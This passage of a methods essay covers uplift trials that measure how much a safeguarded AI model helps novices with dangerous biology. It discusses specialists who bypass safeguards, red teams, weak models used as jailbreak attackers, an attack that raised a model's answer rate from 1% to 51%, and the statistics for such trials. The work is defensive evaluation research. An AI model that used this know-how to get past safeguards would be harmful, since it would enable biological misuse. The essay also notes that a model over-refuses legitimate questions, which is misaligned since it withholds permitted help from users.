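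A participant helped by a specialist in bypassing safeguards represents a novice who has found a published bypass or has a capable friend. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a test of a model's maximum performance may require such help or a model without safeguards. The specialist can work out of sight and pass on only the model's answers, so that participants never learn the method, and the organisers can report any bypass to the provider. If the specialist gets every request answered, the remaining gap between this arm and a helpful-only arm comes from worse answers and lost time. The result is too high for novices in general, because not all of them have such help, and the trial can't show how many do.

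To imitate safeguards, organisers can program a helpful-only model to refuse a set share of requests, and vary that share between arms to see how behaviour changes with the strictness of the safeguards. A trial with one set of safeguards can't show this. In an invented example, 10% of participants succeed in the control arm, 25% when the model refuses nothing, 22% when it refuses 50% of their requests, and 14% when it refuses 90%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the real safeguards withhold 70% of what a persistent novice asks for. A straight line between the last two arms gives a success rate of 18%, 8 points above the control rate.

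How the organisers program refusals partly determines the result. If the model refuses 80% of attempts at random, participants get an answer after five attempts on average and soon learn to repeat themselves. If it always refuses certain topics, retrying never works for those topics. Real filters fall somewhere in between, and people can learn how they behave.

Another version makes participants wait a set time for each answer, with the delay standing in for the effort of evading safeguards. This would test Clymer and colleagues' assumption that safeguards delay an attacker without changing which requests he makes. Either version may involve deceiving participants, and under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, deception requires an ethics board's approval and an explanation to participants afterwards.

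Novices can work with a helpful-only model while a separate red team measures how long it takes to get answers from the safeguarded one. The uplift model then combines the two results. Novices don't have to learn a bypass, but the organisers still have to screen them because they will use an unrestricted model. When the provider updates its safeguards, only the red team has to repeat its work. The resulting uplift estimate is usually too high for novices, because the red team is more skilled, but it can be too low if attackers share bypasses or take refused requests to another model.

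*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would strengthen a red team. Real attackers may put in much more effort than a company's testers, so the testers would get advantages to compensate, such as less strict filters or full knowledge of the safeguards. The red team would also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may have the same blind spots when testing them.

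If a red team is stronger than the attacker it represents, its failure to get past the safeguards is reassuring, but a success is hard to interpret because there is no established way to convert the team's advantage into hours of effort. Developers could estimate the conversion by having comparable teams attack the same system with and without the advantage. Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of getting past safeguards to overall risk.

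In a long, open trial, participants can work for months while the provider updates its safeguards and bans accounts as usual, and they may use any other model. All five responses to a blocked request can occur. This is the most expensive design, and it is hard to tell which safeguard or tool produced the result. Participants might also try to get past the safeguards of companies that never agreed to take part, so organisers need those companies' permission.

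The control arm should also have access to the other models, as in the invented trial. Reflection AI made a related comparison between a pre-release version of Beam and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. It tested whether Beam gave novices with no scientific education beyond school more help in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The comparison addresses what Beam's release would add to what attackers already have, although the trial was small and covered only one virus.

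| Design | Responses it captures | Likely error for a committed novice working alone | Cost | Main ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Giving up, some retrying | Too low | Low | Few beyond those of any uplift trial |
| Paying people to persist | Retrying, learning | Too low if the bonus is small | Medium | Novices practise getting past safeguards |
| Providing a specialist | The benefit of someone else's bypass | Too high | Medium | The bypass could leak |
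| Imitating the safeguards | Giving up, retrying, and substitution if allowed | Either way, depending on how the refusals work | High, because it needs several arms | Deception, and access to a helpful-only model |
| Using a separate red team | Retrying and learning, by experts | Usually too high | High at first, lower for repeats | Access to a helpful-only model |
| Running a long, open trial | All five | Either way, depending on the volunteers | Highest | Other companies' safeguards, and public sharing of bypasses |

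The helpful-only trial with a separate red team is probably the most practical basis for deciding whether to release a model, because developers already run both. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show what novices do between refusals. A smaller arm of people paid to persist could test this directly, for instance by recording how many refused requests they skip and how many they take to other tools.

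### Weaker models in place of novices

Human trials are slow. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ethics review, the experiments and their interpretation could take weeks to months. Some researchers therefore use a weaker model as the attacker. Brown and colleagues gave a weak model that refuses nothing access to a strong model with safeguards, and defined

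misuse uplift = success rate using the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the 50 biology questions when asked directly, and about 51% under the most successful attack that Brown and colleagues tried. They had discarded the questions that weak models could answer, so the weak model did badly alone by design. Uplift on an ordinary mix of tasks would therefore probably be smaller.

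Unlike volunteers, a weak model can repeat the test after every safeguard update. But it doesn't get tired, bored or afraid of arrest, so it may persist far longer than a novice would. It also can't do laboratory work or ask a friend for help, so it may miss ways a person would succeed.

Organisers could calibrate the weak model by running it alongside people in one trial. If it got past the safeguards twice as often as the people did, they might halve its success rate after the next update to estimate people's. That assumes the ratio stays the same when the safeguards change, which the Lucas critique gives reason to doubt. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested a more modest use, having AI agents try the tasks in a pilot study so that organisers find faults before recruiting anyone.

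### Refusals, bans and dropouts

Medical researchers normally compare patients by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. This is called *intention-to-treat* analysis, and the 33 guidelines make it the primary analysis for AI trials as well. It matters especially in a safeguarded arm, where refusals and bans are part of the treatment. Someone who stops using the model after a refusal has responded to the safeguards, so the analyst should not exclude them from the analysis.

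The guidelines also recommend a secondary analysis of participants who complied with their assigned condition, for example by using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. In a safeguarded arm, that criterion would mostly keep people whom the model did not refuse or who got past the refusals.

The effect can be large. In one case from the invented trial, 80 of 600 people got past the safeguards, 180 abandoned the task and 340 used the search engine. The control rate is 10%.

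| How the analyst treats the 600 people | Success rate | Residual uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone, with those who quit as failures | 54 of 600, or 9% | −1 point |
| Counts everyone, and gives those who quit the control arm's 10% chance | 72 of 600, or 12% | 2 points |
| Leaves out the 180 who quit | 54 of 420, or 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| Keeps only the 80 who got through | 20 of 80, or 25% | 15 points |

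The first row is the intention-to-treat result, and it correctly describes these volunteers. The second row is a better guide to an attacker who would go back to the search engine instead of quitting. Analysts can report both if they choose the rules before seeing the data. The last two rows compare a selected group with an unselected control arm, and the last row would make the safeguards look useless even though they stopped most people.

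Organisers also need a rule for replacing banned accounts. If they replace an account at once, they remove an obstacle that a real attacker would face. If they never replace it, they assume that a real attacker couldn't get another. A reasonable compromise is to replace the account but deduct from the participant's allowance a time penalty like the one in Clymer and colleagues' red-team tests.

### Time to first success

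The share of participants who get past the safeguards depends on when the trial ends, so organisers should also record how long each person took. Some people will still be trying at the end, and organisers will know only that they needed more time than they spent. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a study ends, lets organisers include these people without making up a time for them.

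People who quit early are harder to handle. Suppose 100 people start and 20 get through within two hours. Another 50 then quit, and 15 of the remaining 30 get through over the next eight hours. In all, 35% have got through. The standard survival calculation treats the people who quit as if the organisers had merely lost sight of them, and assumes that they would have done as well as those who stayed. Of the original group, 80% had not got through after two hours, and half of those who continued had not got through after ten, so the calculation gives

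1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The 35% figure applies to these volunteers, and the 60% figure estimates what would happen if nobody quit. The 60% is probably too high, because people who quit tend to be those who were making little progress. If the people who quit would have done no better than those who stayed, the figure for a group that never gives up lies between 35% and 60%. The organisers can narrow this range by paying a random subset of volunteers to continue.

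The records should also show when each person switched tools, lost an account or completed the task, because getting past the safeguards helps only if enough time remains to use the answers.

### Participants who share

Ordinary statistical methods assume that one participant's result doesn't affect another's. A shared bypass or a shared mistake breaks this assumption. Organisers who want to allow sharing should therefore assign whole groups to arms, and keep groups in different arms apart.

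People in the same group then tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional member provides less new information. The *design effect* measures how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between members' results. A correlation of 0 means that members are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that they all get the same result. For 150 people in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The trial is then about as informative as one with 150 / 3.7, or about 41, independent participants.

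| Correlation | 150 people in groups of 3 | 150 people in groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125 independent participants | 79 |
| 0.3 | 94 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 58 | 18 |

If 12% of the 150 participants succeed, the margin of error is about 5 points either way if they are independent, but about 10 points if grouping reduces the effective sample size to 41. An analyst who ignored the groups would report the smaller margin and be too confident.

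The correlation within groups will usually differ between outcomes. When one bypass serves a whole group, the correlation could be close to 1 for getting past the safeguards but may be much lower for completing the task, which also takes skill. A pilot study can estimate both correlations.

Small groups are statistically efficient but leave out much of the sharing that the trial is meant to capture. The organisers could have some people work alone and others in groups, all with the same model, to measure the effect of sharing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also argues for studying groups when the feared attacker is a group or an institution.

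Information can leak into the control arm, or control participants may use a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, staggered schedules and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to breaking the rules.

### Changing safeguards

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems of uplift trials into nine groups and rated how specific each was to language models. They gave the highest rating to only one, the possibility that the model changes during the trial without the organisers knowing. The usual remedy is for the provider to guarantee a fixed version until the trial ends.

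Keeping the model the same throughout the safeguarded arm is sensible because everyone then has access to the same abilities. But if the safeguards also stay the same, a bypass found on the first day would work until the last, whereas a real attacker would face repairs.

Organisers could let the safeguards change during the trial and record the date of every update. Participants in different arms should start at the same time, so that each update reaches them at the same stage of their work. The result would then apply to a changing product over a stated period. To learn what the updates achieve, the provider could freeze the safeguards for a random half of the safeguarded arm.

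Providers also release new safeguards to some customers before others, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that such phased releases are an underused source of evidence. If the provider decides the order by region or at random, it can compare how often refused users retry with and without the new safeguard. It would not learn whether those users completed a harmful task elsewhere.

Organisers also need a plan in case they lose access to a model. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* had to abandon one part of its study because the chosen model became unavailable before data collection began.

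### Which safeguard acted

To separate the provider's refusals from the blocks of an added filter, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* uses

share blocked = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*,

where *P* is the share that the provider stops and *D* is the share of the remaining requests that the added filter stops. If the provider stops 40% of requests and the filter stops 25% of the rest, the total is 55%. The filter accounts for only 15 of those points, though a log that recorded only the final outcome might credit it with all 55.

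The study tested how well six combinations of model and filter stopped sensitive biology requests without stopping harmless ones. Two passed, but both used the same Claude Opus model, which on its own stopped sensitive requests 55.3 percentage points more often than matched harmless ones. One filter reduced this gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, so the two passes are not evidence that the filters worked.

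A trial should log which component stopped each request. The log doesn't show what would have happened without the filter, because participants might then have asked different questions. Finding that out requires an arm with the filter switched off. Separating the effects of different components matters most when a developer sells access to a model through other companies, which may add filters of their own.

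### Statistical thresholds

The available guidance differs on how strict the significance threshold should be. The 33 guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, to avoid false alarms in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they keep the conventional 0.05 threshold and want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

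For the invented trial, which has to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the two positions turn out to cost nearly the same.

| Threshold for significance | Chance of detecting the rise | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | About 3,800 |
| 0.05 | 95% | About 6,400 |
| 0.005 | 80% | About 6,500 |
| 0.005 | 95% | About 9,700 |

Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities fit a safeguarded arm better, because the developer usually wants to claim that little uplift remains, and the dangerous error is to miss uplift that exists. But their example effect size, a fivefold increase, would be too large here. With a control rate of 10%, a trial with about 28 people per arm would be large enough to detect a rise to 50%, but it would miss a rise to 25% about two times in three.

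They also recommend *equivalence tests*, in which the analyst sets a limit in advance and checks whether the data rule out a larger effect. In the invented trial, with 600 people per arm, the difference between 12% and 10% has a p-value of about 0.27, which a developer might report as "no significant uplift". But the one-sided 95% upper limit on the uplift is just under 5 points. The result would support a claim that residual uplift is below 5 points, but not that it is below 3.

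### Are strong simulated attackers too pessimistic?

Developers can object that large bonuses and specialist help bias the trial against them, much like the uplift model's assumption that every attacker can bypass the safeguards without effort. A developer may then delay a useful model or make its filters stricter.

Stricter filters make a model less useful to legitimate users. In tests for *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about a third of legitimate biology questions before the researcher added any filter. Paskov and colleagues warn that badly designed or poorly reported studies can lead to unnecessarily burdensome rules as well as false confidence.

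The objection is sound if the developer reports only the result for the strongest attacker, but much weaker if it reports results for several attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate results for different user groups and levels of expertise. Lone attackers, for example, mainly gain information and help with problems, while insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, so a model's safeguards do less to stop insiders.

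In the crude model of the safeguarded arm, uplift is zero for novices who stop at the first refusal, 10 points on average for those who persist, and 15 points for those who have a ready-made bypass. The overall uplift depends on how common each type of novice is.

| Who the attackers are | Average residual uplift |
|---|---|
| 70% stop at the first refusal, 25% persist, 5% have a bypass | 3.3 points |
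| 40% stop at the first refusal, 40% persist, 20% have a bypass | 7 points |

A developer with a limit of 5 points would release the model in the first case but not in the second. Nobody has measured these shares, so reporting several results doesn't determine which decision is right, but it lets a critic who thinks the developer has assumed too many casual attackers change the shares and recalculate.

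Each extra kind of attacker needs its own arm, and comparing uplift between groups takes about four times as many people as measuring uplift itself, by the guidelines' estimate. A trial will therefore seldom cover more than two or three kinds. A developer could also emphasise whichever result shows the lowest uplift. To prevent this, the developer can state before the trial which kind of attacker's result the release decision will be based on.

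### What to report, and when the result expires

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result. It names the participants and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period studied, and warns against generalising further. For the invented trial, the statement might read as follows:

> Among novices planning a task on paper, six hours of access to the safeguarded model raised the success rate by 2 percentage points compared with a search engine (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.5). Extending this result to other participants, longer periods of access or later safeguards would require further evidence.

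A safeguarded arm needs some further details, because each of them can change the result:

- the versions of the model and its safeguards, with the dates of any updates;
- the kind of attacker the participants represent, and how they were recruited, trained and paid;
- the rules on accounts, bans, sharing and other models, for every arm;
- how many people the model refused, which component stopped them, and what they did next;
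- how long people took to get past the safeguards, including those who never did;
- how the analyst treated people who quit.

Some standard advice on openness doesn't suit these trials. The guidelines recommend publishing participants' data and offering control participants the AI tool afterwards, which would be unwise if the tool is a helpful-only model and the data contain dangerous answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes register trial plans securely. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured giving some readers more detail than others. For example, a government could see the full results while the public sees only the design and the main figures.

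The report should also give an expiry date for its findings. The trial that Hong and colleagues describe ran in summer 2025, but its results appeared in early 2026, after providers had released newer models. Safeguards can change even faster. The share of harmless biology prompts that one model answered rose by 20 points in about a month. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a trial with the same people six months later would not be a clean comparison, because they would be more used to language models.

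Six months is therefore a reasonable maximum, though it is a judgement rather than a measured figure. Some events should end the result's validity sooner:

- The provider replaces the model or weakens its safeguards.
- Someone publishes a bypass that works on the model.
- A developer releases an open-weight model that is more capable than the tools the control arm had.

An expired result doesn't always require a new trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. Developers would repeat the human trial only for spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. But capability benchmarks alone couldn't predict residual uplift, because a new version may be both more capable and harder to bypass. The prediction would also need a measure of the safeguards, such as the hours a red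 team took to bypass them.
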